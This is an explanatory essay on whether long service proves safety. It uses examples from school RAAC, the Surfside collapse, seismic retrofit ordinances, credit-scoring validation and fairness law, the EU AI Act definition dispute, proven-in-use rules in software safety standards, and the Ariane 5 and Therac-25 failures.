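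By February 2024 the government had confirmed RAAC in 234 schools and colleges, about 1% of the total. Of these, 119 needed rebuilding or major refurbishment, and 110 needed smaller repairs. The department had spent £211 million by October 2025. In April 2026 the government told the House of Commons Education Committee that 71 schools and colleges were now free of RAAC. It promised that by 2029 every affected school would either be free of it or have a rebuilding project "in delivery".

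A project can be "in delivery" long before building work starts. *In delivery?* (Dyson, 2026) reported that in October 2026, 100 schools with RAAC were still waiting for work on their promised rebuilds to begin. The first complete rebuild, at St John's Catholic Primary in Rickmansworth, was finished four years after the routine inspection that closed the school (Dyson, 2026, *The four-year journey of the first RAAC school rebuild*).

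The committee wanted owners of higher-risk school buildings to survey them at least every three to five years. The government accepted this only in part, saying the right interval depends on a building's age, condition and type. It also considers maintenance history the most important influence on a school building's condition. These are reasonable arguments against a single fixed interval, but setting one for each building requires good records. In November 2026 a senior official admitted that the data ministers had used to decide on repair funding was "incomplete" (Dyson (2026), in *DfE's school condition data was 'incomplete', official says*).

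### When age triggers an inspection

In Florida, Miami-Dade County has treated age as a reason to inspect buildings since the 1970s, when it began requiring most larger ones to pass a structural and electrical inspection at 40 years and every ten years after that. Neighbouring Broward County later adopted a similar rule, but most of the state had none.

Champlain Towers South, a 12-storey block of flats on the coast at Surfside in Miami-Dade, was built in 1981 and was due for its first recertification in 2021. In 2018, an engineer hired by the owners' association to prepare for the recertification found major damage to the concrete below the pool deck. The owners spent much of the next three years arguing over the repairs and how to pay for them. On 24 June 2021, before the main repairs had begun, most of the building collapsed and 98 people died.

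NIST (2026), the federal standards institute that investigated the collapse, found that the failure began in the pool deck, a concrete slab resting on the columns of the garage below. The slab broke around one column about three weeks before the collapse and around a second about two weeks later. Neighbouring columns took over the load until they failed too. As the deck fell, it pulled on the base of the tower and damaged two joints that were holding up the floors above.

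The building had stood for 40 years with very little margin of safety. In some places the original design gave the deck less than half the strength that the code of the day required, according to NIST (2026). The builders weakened it further by setting the upper layer of steel bars about two inches below the surface of the slab instead of three quarters of an inch. In one example, they also ran two bars over a column where the drawings called for four. Heavy planters that were not on the drawings, and a layer of sand and paving added in the 1990s, increased the load. Corrosion was most likely the last factor, since the investigators found no specific event that set off the collapse.

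They reached these conclusions partly by building eight full-scale copies of the deck's joints and loading them until they broke. The final report, with recommendations for building codes, is still to come.

In the last weeks, a gate beside the pool deck jammed because the slab under one side had dropped by less than half an inch. It jammed again two weeks later after a drop of about an inch. Water also began to pour down a garage column. Residents and staff noticed these problems, but nobody recognised them as signs that the structure had already started to fail.

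Florida extended age-based inspection to the whole state in 2022. Condominium and cooperative buildings of three or more storeys now need an inspection at 30 years, or at 25 in some places near the coast, and every ten years after that. An engineer or architect starts with a visual examination and must investigate further if it reveals substantial deterioration. Owners' associations must also save for major structural repairs, which many had avoided doing by voting to waive their reserves. Some owners, especially retired people on fixed incomes, have faced sharply higher fees or large one-off bills. The legislature has since relaxed some of the deadlines and funding rules.

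The earlier inspection should catch more corrosion. It is less likely to catch a design with half the required strength, because under the law the inspection is not meant to determine whether a building complies with the building code. At Surfside, an inspection at 30 years might have led to earlier repairs of the leaking deck. But someone would have had to redo the calculations and check where the steel bars were to discover how weak the deck had been since 1981.

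### Ordering owners to strengthen what still stands

A city can also end an exemption without waiting for a building to be renovated, suffer damage or reach a certain age. Los Angeles did this in 1981 for about 8,000 old brick buildings, and owners had strengthened or demolished most of them before the Northridge earthquake.

In 2015 the city extended the approach to wooden apartment blocks with ground-floor parking, where there are too few walls to resist sideways force, and to older concrete buildings with too little steel in their columns. One such wooden block, Northridge Meadows, collapsed in 1994 and killed 16 people. The ordinance covers more than 12,000 of the wooden buildings, which have seven years to comply after the city's order, and more than 1,000 of the concrete ones, which have 25 years.

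By city estimates, strengthening a typical wooden building costs roughly $60,000 to $130,000, while strengthening a large concrete one can cost millions. Owners have strengthened well over half of the wooden buildings, but work on many of the concrete ones has hardly begun.

Owners objected that they had bought lawful buildings, many of which had survived the Northridge earthquake, and now had to pay for work that would not bring in higher rent. Survival is weak evidence of safety if the shaking at that site was moderate, or if nobody looked behind the plaster afterwards. The objection about money is stronger, because a small landlord may not be able to borrow $100,000, and much of the benefit goes to tenants, neighbours and the emergency services.

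Tenants worried about rent increases, months of noise, lost parking and landlords who might use the work to push them out. The city let owners of rent-controlled buildings pass on half the cost to tenants, up to $38 a month for ten years. For a $90,000 job on a building with ten flats, each household would pay about $37.50 a month before interest. That is a modest price for a much lower risk of being crushed, but many tenants already struggle to pay their rent, and they can't refuse the charge.

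Owners of concrete buildings get 25 years to strengthen them because of these costs. If an owner takes the full 25 years, the building has about a 5% chance of experiencing its design earthquake before the work is done, by the same calculation as for the steel frames.

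## Do decades of use validate a credit score?

American lenders have used FICO, the general-purpose credit score from the company Fair Isaac, since 1989, through booms, recessions and a vast number of loans. The score is tested every month, when borrowers either pay their bills or don't, while a steel frame may stand for centuries before an earthquake tests its joints. This makes credit scoring a much better case for trusting long use than Panalba or the welded frames. But the record covers only people who got credit, and it doesn't show whether the score works as well for one group as for another unless somebody checks.

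### How a scorecard works

A scorecard is a formula that turns facts about an applicant into an estimated chance of default, which often means a payment at least 90 days late. The traditional way to build one is logistic regression. The developer takes a few thousand past loans, some repaid and some not, and a computer finds the weight for each fact that makes those recorded outcomes most probable. Suppose the result is:

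z = −2 + 0.9 × (missed payments last year) + 1.5 × (share of credit limit in use) − 0.1 × (years since first account)

Here z is the natural logarithm of the odds of default, and 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts it into a probability. The table applies the formula to two invented applicants.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Missed payments | none: 0 | one: +0.9 |
| Share of limit in use | 20%: +0.3 | 60%: +0.9 |
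| Years since first account | ten: −1.0 | four: −0.4 |
| z | −2.7 | −0.6 |
| Chance of default | 6% | 35% |

Each further missed payment multiplies the odds of default by e^0.9, or about 2.5. Lenders usually convert z into points, with more points for less risk. If every 20 points halve the odds of default, a missed payment lowers the score by 26 points, and Ana scores 61 points more than Ben. The computer calculated the 26-point reduction from the old loans, and nobody chose it.

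### What repayment does test

Lenders detect almost every default on the loans they make, because they notice within weeks when a borrower stops paying and have a strong incentive to record it. They also see enough defaults to estimate how often they occur, while an engineer with a failure-free record has no failures to estimate from. If a lender has made 2,000 loans in one score band and 100 of them default, the default rate for that band is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 6%.

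Long use can therefore show whether a score ranks accepted borrowers correctly. Statisticians often measure this with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter had a worse score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

A credit score can keep ranking borrowers correctly while its predicted default rates become inaccurate. If a recession doubles the default rate in every score band, the order of the bands stays the same, but a lender who planned for 5% losses faces 10%. Some of the agreement between scores and outcomes may also be self-fulfilling, because lenders charge low scorers more interest and higher payments make default more likely.

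### The applicants nobody lent to

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a lender in a year. The lender earns $100 on each loan that is repaid and loses $900 on each default, so it breaks even at a default rate of 10%. It accepts the 600 applicants with the best scores and rejects the other 400, whose predicted default rate is 25%. Among the rejected applicants, 100 have "thin" files, meaning that the credit bureaus know little about them, perhaps because they recently moved to the country.

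| | Predicted defaults | Defaults if the score is right | Defaults if it is wrong about thin files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 accepted | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 300 rejected, ordinary files | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 100 rejected, thin files | 25 | 25 | 5 |
| **Defaults the lender sees** | | **30** | **30** |

Rejecting the thin-file applicants saved the lender $15,000 if the score is right. If it is wrong, the lender gave up $5,000 in profit and turned away 95 people who would have repaid. In both cases, the lender's books show 600 loans and 30 defaults, exactly as the score predicted.

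Another thirty years of lending this way would not show whether the rejected applicants would have repaid. Based on the first year's loans, the default rate among all 1,000 applicants could be anywhere from 3%, if every rejected applicant would have repaid, to 43%, if none would have. After thirty years the lender has records of 18,000 loans and 12,000 rejections, and the range is still 3% to 43%.

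Lenders often estimate how rejected applicants would have behaved, a practice called "reject inference". The simplest version assumes that they would have repaid as often as accepted applicants with similar features, which is what is in doubt. A lender can also check whether rejected applicants later repaid a loan from another lender. That is better evidence, but the other lender may have chosen those people because it knew something good about them.

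The direct test is to lend to some of the people the score would reject. In the example, the lender could accept 40 of the thin-file applicants at random. It should see about ten defaults if the score is right and about two if it is wrong. If the score is right, the experiment costs about $6,000. This is a cheap way to learn something the lender can't learn from decades of ordinary lending, although lending to people who probably can't repay also harms them.

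### Is the score equally good for everyone?

An accurate overall default rate can also mask errors among the accepted borrowers. Suppose that 540 of the 600 loans went to a large group and 60 to a small one, and that the score predicted a 5% default rate in both. If 24 people in the large group default and six in the small one, the total is 30, as predicted. But the small group's default rate is 10%, twice the prediction.

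With only 60 loans this could be luck, since six or more defaults would happen about 8% of the time even if the true rate were 5%. More years of use do help here, because after thirty years at the same rates the small group would have 180 defaults instead of the expected 90, which luck can't explain. But somebody has to record each borrower's group, and outside mortgage lending, American rules generally stop lenders from asking about race.

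In 2003 Congress asked the Federal Reserve to study credit scoring. The resulting *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects on the Availability and Affordability of Credit* (2007) used the credit records of about 300,000 people, drawn at random from one of the national bureaus in June 2003 and updated at the end of 2004. Credit records don't include race, so the researchers had them matched with Social Security data. They then compared two commercial scores and one they built themselves with how people paid their debts over those 18 months.

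The scores predicted default within every major group studied, but average scores differed a great deal between groups. The average percentile rank was about 54 for non-Hispanic white people, 38 for Hispanic people and 26 for Black people.

A gap in average scores doesn't show that a score is inaccurate, since the groups also differed in how often they defaulted. Comparing people with the same score is more informative. Black borrowers, who had lower scores on average, defaulted somewhat more often than their scores predicted, so the score was too generous to them. Critics of credit scoring might not have expected this. Asian borrowers and recent immigrants, who had short credit histories, defaulted less often than predicted. A lender would probably not have noticed that the score was too harsh on them.

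The researchers also tested whether facts such as the number of accounts stood in for race. They rebuilt their model using only white borrowers, so it couldn't pick up differences between races, and the other groups' scores hardly changed. But they found that some of the facts stood in partly for age, which slightly lowered older people's scores.

In *How Costly Is Noise?*, Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson (2021) studied a different kind of error. They combined credit records for some 50 million Americans with data on income, race and mortgage applications, and measured how precisely a widely used score separated people who would default from those who wouldn't. The score was about 5% less accurate for minority borrowers than for others, and about 10% less accurate for low-income borrowers than for richer ones.

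A less precise score can harm a group even if it is right on average. Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, 13 of whom would default. In the first group, a precise score separates 80 people with a 5% risk from 20 with a 45% risk. In the second, the files contain so little information that everyone gets the same estimate of 13%. A lender that accepts risks up to 10% will approve 80 people in the first group and nobody in the second, even though 87 of them would have repaid. In this extreme case, comparing predicted with actual defaults would reveal no error in either group's scores.

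Blattner and Nelson traced most of the noise to the credit files rather than the formula. Minority and low-income borrowers more often had thin files, or files in which a single missed payment had a large effect, and a more flexible model did little to reduce the noise. They estimated that equally precise scores would remove about half the gap in mortgage approvals. That figure comes from an economic model of the mortgage market, so it is less certain than the difference in accuracy.

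Evidence from Europe suggests that the choice of method can matter too. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) compares logistic regression with newer methods on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. None of the models in the basic comparison used sensitive data such as ethnicity. The table shows the AUC for each version and the approval rate of a disadvantaged ethnic and economic group as a share of the other applicants' rate.

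| Model | AUC | Relative approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| Model trained to reduce the disparity | 0.765 | 0.84 |

With logistic regression, creditworthy members of the disadvantaged group were 16.5 percentage points less likely to be approved than other creditworthy applicants, so the old method was already unfair. The neural network predicted better but widened the gap. The version trained to reduce the disparity was both more accurate and fairer than logistic regression, so a lender who kept the familiar method would have done worse than it needed to on both measures. These results come from one lender, and the size of the gaps may well differ elsewhere.

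### Empirically derived and statistically sound

American law has a standard for scoring systems, and it does ask for a record. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, recognises a class of "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" systems. The text published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, or CFPB, sets four conditions:

- The developer must base the system on a comparison of creditworthy and non-creditworthy people who applied within a reasonable preceding period.
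- Its purpose must be to evaluate creditworthiness with respect to the lender's legitimate business interests.
- The developer must build and validate it with accepted statistical methods.
- The lender must periodically revalidate it and adjust it as needed to keep its predictive ability.

A lender may buy a credit scoring system from someone else, but must validate it on its own borrowers once it has enough of them. If the system fails, it loses its status for that lender, even if it works well for others. This rule is much stricter than grandfathering, and in one respect stricter than most proven-in-use arguments, because a system must keep passing validation even if it passed ten years ago.

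The standard is narrower than its name suggests, though. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2*, the official commentary, explains that the four conditions determine whether a system may use the applicant's age as a predictive factor. A lender can still use a system that fails them, but has to treat age more cautiously. Even a system that passes may not count old age against an applicant.

The regulation sets no interval for revalidation, but the commentary suggests two ways to do it. A lender can calculate the delinquency rate in its loan portfolio for each range of scores, or check whether recent applicants still resemble the people on whom it validated the system. The first method leaves out everyone the lender rejected. The second includes them, but it compares applicants' characteristics and can't show whether those rejected would have repaid. Neither method requires the lender to compare accuracy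 across groups. The lender in the example above, which wrongly rejected 95 good customers a year, would pass both checks.

### The end of the effects test

Until 2026, another part of Regulation B gave lenders a reason to check how their rules affected different groups. Under the "effects test", also called disparate impact, a neutral lending rule could be unlawful if it harmed a protected group much more than others and the lender had no good business reason for it. Nobody had to prove that the lender meant to discriminate. According to the older commentary, this test could be used to challenge neutral factors in a credit score.

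On 22 April 2026 the CFPB removed the effects test. The summary in CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* states that the Act "does not recognize disparate-impact liability" and that the amendments bring lenders' obligations into line with the statute. The commentary no longer includes the sentence about neutral factors. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the agency received about 64,500 comments, mostly opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. The rule took effect on 21 July.

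The regulation had contained the effects test since 1977. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, by the consumer law organisation NCLC, links the test's removal to an April 2025 executive order directing agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their rules and enforcement. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate impact claims, Berry (2026) reported in August in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

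On 29 October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing and development association, represented by NCLC and the Legal Defense Fund, sued to overturn the rule. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, sets out their case that credit discrimination persists, sometimes in new forms that involve AI. Their suit was the second against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. The courts will have to decide what the 1974 statute means, which doesn't depend on whether any particular score is fair.

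Lenders still may not use race or sex as a variable, and deliberate discrimination remains illegal. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* notes that California, Massachusetts and New Jersey keep their own strict rules. But unfair scores usually don't use race, and their developers usually don't intend harm. The southern European model left out sensitive facts and still produced a wide gap. Fewer American lenders will probably compare groups now that they have less legal reason to, which makes such a fault less likely to be detected even as the number of loans grows.

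### The long life of Classic FICO

The American mortgage market shows how long a credit score can stay in use. In 2019, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-controlled companies that buy a large share of the country's mortgages, still required lenders to supply FICO 5 from one credit bureau, FICO 4 from another and FICO 2 from the third, according to a rule from their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA, 2019). These three versions, which the industry calls "Classic FICO", were already well over a decade old, and Fair Isaac had long been selling newer ones to other lenders.

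Congress had passed a law in 2018 to open the market to competing scores. The law lists what Fannie and Freddie must consider before they approve a model, and FHFA includes among these factors the model's "historical record" of predicting behaviour such as default. Unlike a new building or drug, a new credit score can have a kind of record before anyone uses it, so this factor does not permanently favour the old score. Analysts take credit reports from ten years ago, calculate what the new score would have been, and compare it with what the borrowers went on to do.

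FHFA approved two successors to Classic FICO, FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0, in October 2022. Both use "trended" data, which show how a person's balances have changed over time, while Classic FICO uses a snapshot. Someone who is steadily paying off a $5,000 debt and someone whose debt has just climbed to $5,000 can look much the same in a snapshot.

The old score stayed in use after the approval because lenders, insurers and investors had built their software and prices around it, and the switch took years to organise. The trade journalist Liezel Once (2026) reported in *FHFA opens VantageScore 4.0 to all GSE lenders immediately* that a VantageScore pilot limited to 50 lenders began on 1 May 2026, and that the agency opened the score to all lenders on 4 September. By the end of August, the new score had been used in more than 9% of the mortgages that the two companies had packaged for investors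 since the pilot began.

FICO 10T is further behind. *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T* (Once, 2026) gives December 2027 as the target for the first loans and September 2028 for general use. Meanwhile, 37% of September's applications for conventional loans in Fannie Mae's underwriting system carried a VantageScore. Classic FICO also remains in use. *GSEs, Rocket give lenders new reasons to adopt VantageScore* (Sinnock, 2026) reports that, as of late September, the two companies had aligned their pricing for loans scored either way.

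Which score a lender uses can matter a lot to a borrower. *Once* quotes an executive at a large mortgage lender who described customers with, for example, a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708, a difference large enough to save them thousands of dollars. A loan originator said that people with long credit histories tend to do worse under VantageScore. Neither example shows which score is right, because that would require following the borrowers and comparing their defaults.

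The historical data for FICO 10T, published in July 2026, allow some of that comparison. They cover loans that Fannie and Freddie acquired between April 2013 and September 2025. Nearly all of those borrowers had first passed a screen that used Classic FICO, usually with a score of at least 620. Analysts can use the data to test whether FICO 10T ranks these borrowers better than Classic FICO did, but not how it would rank the people Classic FICO kept out, who are also missing from Classic FICO's own record.

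The same gap weakens the main claim for VantageScore, that it can score about 33 million more adults than FICO's models. It reportedly rates 77% of some 24 million people with dormant files as "near prime" or "prime". These ratings are predictions, and few of these people will have had a recent mortgage to check them against. If lenders now accept many of these applicants, the next few years will provide the missing outcomes, much like the experiment with thin-file applicants.

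### Paragraph 42

In Europe, the age of scoring methods has become part of an argument about whether a credit score counts as AI. The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness as high-risk. If a bank's scorecard doesn't meet the Act's definition of AI, the high-risk duties don't apply to it.

The European Commission's guidelines on the definition of an AI system exclude, in paragraph 42, systems that improve, speed up or approximate "well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". The Commission reasons that these models can infer but don't go beyond "basic data processing". One sign of this, it says, could be that a system "has been used in consolidated manner for many years". "Consolidated" probably means "established" here, as similar words do in several other European languages.

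Many people took the passage to exempt ordinary scorecards. On the day the guidelines appeared, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system* that they excluded systems based on logistic regression, as banks had requested. Paragraph 49 gives this reading some support because it excludes any system whose performance a "basic statistical learning rule" could match, even if the system technically uses machine learning.

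The ICCL reads paragraph 42 much more narrowly, as covering only systems for improving mathematical optimisation and mentioning logistic regression only in that context. It relies on paragraph 45, which distinguishes adjustments that make a system compute more efficiently from adjustments to its "decision making models". Fitting a logistic regression to decide who gets a benefit or a loan is the second kind, so on this reading the Act still covers the scorecard.

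The rest of the guidelines mostly supports the ICCL. The examples after paragraph 42 are a weather simulation that uses machine learning to approximate cloud physics and a satellite system that allocates bandwidth, and neither makes anything like a decision about a person. Paragraph 46 limits basic data processing to systems that involve no learning or modelling at any stage, such as a database query or a spreadsheet, but a scorecard's weights come from past loans. Paragraph 33 describes a spam filter that learns from emails people have labelled "spam" or "not spam" as an AI system, and a scorecard learns in the same way from loans labelled "repaid" or "defaulted". The systems that paragraph 49 excludes, such as one that always predicts the historical average, are also far simpler than a scorecard.

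Still, banks could use the wording to argue that scorecards fall outside the Act. The sentence is muddled on either reading, because logistic regression is a statistical model that analysts fit with an optimisation method, not an optimisation method itself. If the drafters had wanted to keep scorecards inside the Act, logistic regression was an odd example to give of something outside it.

The appeal to many years of use is the weakest part of the passage. Long use is at most weak evidence that a technique is simple. Banks have used neural networks to detect card fraud since the early 1990s, and paragraph 34 of the same guidelines lists fraud detection trained on labelled transactions as an example of AI. A simple method can also treat people unfairly, as the southern European scorecard did. The ICCL called the reasoning "bizarre" in February 2025, but the version of the guidelines dated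 29 July 2025 kept the sentence, with a footnote on the Act's separate exemption for systems already on the market.

None of this is binding. The Commission states in paragraph 7 that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, so a bank that relies on Bertuzzi's reading risks the court disagreeing.

### Credit scoring as a high-risk use

In May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* for consultation. According to *High Risk AI in Financial Services*, a summary by the law firm William Fry, the draft names credit scoring models for consumer loans and mortgages as high-risk, whether the lender built or bought them. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2026), notes that banks had been watching this category closely because they already follow strict rules on their models.

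This makes it harder to believe that the Commission considers ordinary scorecards exempt, because logistic regression has long been the standard method for the models it names. But the high-risk category still applies only to systems that meet the definition of AI, so the draft doesn't settle the dispute over paragraph 42. The draft does discuss that definition, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which said the consultation would end on 23 June, with a final version to follow. These guidelines won't be binding either, although Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* notes that national authorities are expected to follow them.

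These duties start in December 2027, sixteen months later than first planned, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, is urging lenders not to wait. IT Finanzmagazin's *Für den Bias-Test im Kreditscoring bleibt nur ein Jahr* (2026) explains that retraining a scoring model takes months, so a lender that first tests for bias in the autumn of 2027 may find a problem it has no time to fix.

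## When does past service count towards certifying software?

Safety software should fail so rarely that engineers may have no failures to judge it by. Even so, industrial plants, aircraft and cars each have a standard that lets a good service record replace some of the usual evidence. *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, a guide from the chip maker Analog Devices, lists proven in use as an alternative path to compliance in both the industrial and the car standard.

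| | IEC 61508 (industrial plants) | DO-178C (aircraft) | ISO 26262 (cars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use without a failure | 3 million to 3 billion hours, as guidance | Agreed case by case | 12 million to 1.2 billion hours |
| Changes to the product | A significant design change ends the record | Version control, with analysis of each change | Analysis of each change |
| Old and new conditions | The same, or analysis and tests of any difference | Relevant to the new aircraft | The same, or very nearly |
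| Failure reports | All failures, sorted into safe and dangerous | All problems, with their causes and corrections | Reported failures that could endanger people |
| What the record replaces | Proof that developers followed the standard | Evidence for some of the standard's objectives | Chosen steps of the development process |

### Industrial plants: IEC 61508

IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, or SILs. For a safety function that runs continuously, SIL 1 allows at most one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours on average, and each higher level allows a tenth as many as the level below it.

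Hardware and software get credit for past service separately. A maker of valves or relays can use field records instead of a predicted rate of random hardware failures. Intertek's *How Operational History Can Justify Safety Integrity Level Capability* (2026), by a consultant at a certification company, suggests at least 100 units and between 1 million and more than 100 million hours of use. Engineers then calculate an upper limit on the failure rate, usually at 70% to 90% confidence. With no failures in T hours, the limit is 1.2/T at 70% confidence and 3/T at 95%. A record with one failure is still usable, but the 70% limit rises to 2.4/T, so the manufacturer needs twice as many hours to reach the same limit.

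This credit does not waive any software requirements. For example, a valve controller whose circuits have never failed still needs separate evidence that its program is sound.

For existing software, the 2010 edition offers three routes. The supplier can show that the developers followed the standard, claim that the software is proven in use, or have someone assess the development afterwards. The second route was defective because its conditions were in a part of the standard that excludes software. A technical specification, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016), supplied separate conditions and limited the claim to SIL 1 and SIL 2, so no length of service is enough for a SIL 3 function.

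According to the electronics company Omron, if the new conditions of use differ from the old ones, the supplier must show by analysis and testing that hidden design faults are unlikely enough. Past service also counts only for the functions that were used, so ten years of opening valves is not evidence that a controller can close them reliably.

Annex D of the standard's Part 7 gives guidance on how much past use is needed to support a claim about software. The table compares the annex's figures, as Daniels and Tudor reproduce them, with those of Ladkin and Littlewood. Both sets of figures are for 95% confidence and assume no failures.

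| Level | Highest allowed rate | Annex D (2010) | Ladkin and Littlewood |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 3 million hours | 300,000 hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million hours | 30 million hours | 3 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million hours | 300 million hours | 30 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million hours | 3 billion hours | 300 million hours |

Each level covers a tenfold range of failure rates. Annex D requires enough hours of operation to reach the strict end of that range, while Ladkin and Littlewood calculate the hours needed to reach the lenient end.

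The required hours of use are often easy to accumulate. A thousand devices running continuously reach 30 million hours in under three and a half years. But in *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2013) reported that most people thought companies were unlikely to have data of the necessary quality even for safety integrity level (SIL) 2.

Annex D also recommended this approach for operating systems, but Ladkin and Littlewood doubt that it can work there. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives the example of a supplier who has 100 million hours of failure-free logs and wants to use an operating system for a SIL 3 function. That is more than three times the lower requirement in the table, but the logs are weak evidence if nobody can show that future inputs will resemble those already logged.

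The guidance is about to change. Voting on the third edition of Part 7 closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC (2026) lists a revised Annex D with new explanations and examples. The contents list of a draft, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), has entries for the conditions a record must meet and for examples of difficulties with statistical modelling. Part 3, on software, reached its final draft this summer, and IEC lists the 2016 specification as one of its predecessors.

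### Aircraft and cars

DO-178C, which replaced DO-178B in 2011 with few changes to the core text, has no table of required service hours. The applicant proposes an amount of service early in the project, and the aviation authority decides whether to accept it. The right amount depends on how much harm a failure could do, how far the old environment differs from the new one, which objectives the record is meant to satisfy, and what other evidence there is.

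The standard sorts software into levels by the harm a failure could cause. Daniels and Tudor point out that, according to the standard, a level should not be treated as a failure rate. An applicant therefore can't meet a level simply by showing a certain number of hours without failure. Service history is more useful for filling a gap in the evidence, for example when a supplier has lost some of the test records for an old component.

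Some companies want service history to count for more. Daniels and Tudor describe strong lobbying to allow software that wasn't developed to any safety standard, if it has enough service history. In 2021 the American and European bodies behind DO-178C directed a joint committee to write guidance on service history and on commercial and open-source software.

ISO 26262 is more specific. A proven-in-use claim requires 12 million hours without a relevant failure at level A, the least demanding, 120 million at levels B and C, and 1.2 billion at level D, the most demanding. A million cars that each run for 400 hours a year would reach 1.2 billion hours in three years. Each car must also have run for more than an average year's driving time before its hours count, which partly answers Daniels and Tudor's objection to adding up many short runs.

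But the 1.2 billion hours give only 70% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion per hour. A product that just misses this target would still have a 30% chance of producing such a record. For 95% confidence, a carmaker would need 3 billion hours.

The count also includes only failures that somebody reports to the manufacturer. If the steering assistance cuts out for a second, the driver may blame the road, or a garage may find nothing wrong and return the car.

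### Why software without wear can fail at random

A program given the same inputs from the same starting state should do the same thing, so any randomness in its failures has to come from the inputs.

Suppose a heating controller mishandles a temperature reading of exactly zero. It does so every time. In a warm city the reading may never occur, while in a cold one it may occur 50 times in a winter, on days that nobody can predict. The chance that the program fails on its next input is

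p = Σ P(x) f(x)

Here P(x) is the chance of receiving input x, and f(x) is 1 if the program mishandles that input and 0 if it doesn't. P depends on the program's surroundings, so moving the controller to a colder city can change its failure rate even though the code, and therefore f, stays the same.

Bev Littlewood and Nick Tudor had disagreed about software reliability for years but came close to agreement in 2015. In *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, Littlewood (2015) welcomed Tudor's remark that the environment is random, not the software. Tudor still held that software therefore has no reliability of its own, so Littlewood suggested speaking of the reliability of software and its environment as a pair.

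Software can fail if its new inputs differ even slightly from those in its service records. Some control software has a maintenance mode, switched on by a particular combination of inputs, in which it displays its internal data and stops doing its normal job. Ladkin's 2015 paper describes a hypothetical customer whose inputs match the supplier's records except that this combination occasionally occurs. The software would occasionally fail for that customer, although the supplier's records show nothing wrong.

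The calculation also assumes that one use of the software doesn't affect the next. Software that stores past inputs can sometimes meet this assumption. For example, a monitor might store the last few temperatures to detect a rapid rise. Its alarms can count as independent of each other if engineers treat the whole sequence of readings as a single input and reset the software afterwards.

### Ariane 5

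The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched on 4 June 1996, used navigation software from Ariane 4, which had flown successfully for years. The rocket was lost within about 40 seconds.

1. A routine aligned the navigation unit before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, so that controllers could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. Ariane 5 had no use for this, but its engineers kept the routine.
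2. The routine calculated a number related to the rocket's sideways speed and converted it to a format that can't hold anything above 32,767. On Ariane 4's path the number stayed well below that limit, so the programmers had left out a check to save processor time.
3. Ariane 5 gained sideways speed about five times as fast. Some 37 seconds after ignition, the number passed the limit and the navigation unit shut down. The backup unit ran the same software and had shut down in the same way a fraction of a second earlier.
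4. The failed unit sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct an error that didn't exist. The rocket turned sharply, began to break up and destroyed itself.

Ariane 5 did not meet the requirement that old and new operating conditions match. Another hundred Ariane 4 launches would not have revealed the fault, because none of them would have produced the high value that triggered it. A ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have revealed it in under a minute, but the unit's specification didn't include the new flight path, and nobody ran that test.

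### Therac-25

The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), massively overdosed six patients between June 1985 and January 1987, and several died. The machine could treat patients with either a weak electron beam or X-rays, which it made by firing a beam about a hundred times stronger at a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path, and the strong beam was extremely dangerous if the target wasn't there.

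In March 1986, an operator at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, then changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software missed changes made during that time. One part of the program had already prepared the strong beam for X-rays, while another read the corrected entry and moved the turntable to the electron position. The patient received about a hundred times the intended dose. The same thing happened to another patient three weeks later, and both patients died.

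The clinic had treated more than 500 patients with the machine over two years without such an accident. Beginners typed too slowly to trigger the fault. As operators became more practised, they made corrections faster, so the conditions of use changed even though no one had replaced the machine or the software.

The older Therac-20 had the same fault, but it also had independent circuits that cut off a dangerous beam. After the Texas accidents, a physicist at a teaching centre in Chicago investigated why its Therac-20 blew fuses up to three times a week whenever a new class of students arrived, then worked normally for months. The students edited the settings in unusual ways, and some of their edits triggered the fault, but the fuses blew before anyone got hurt.

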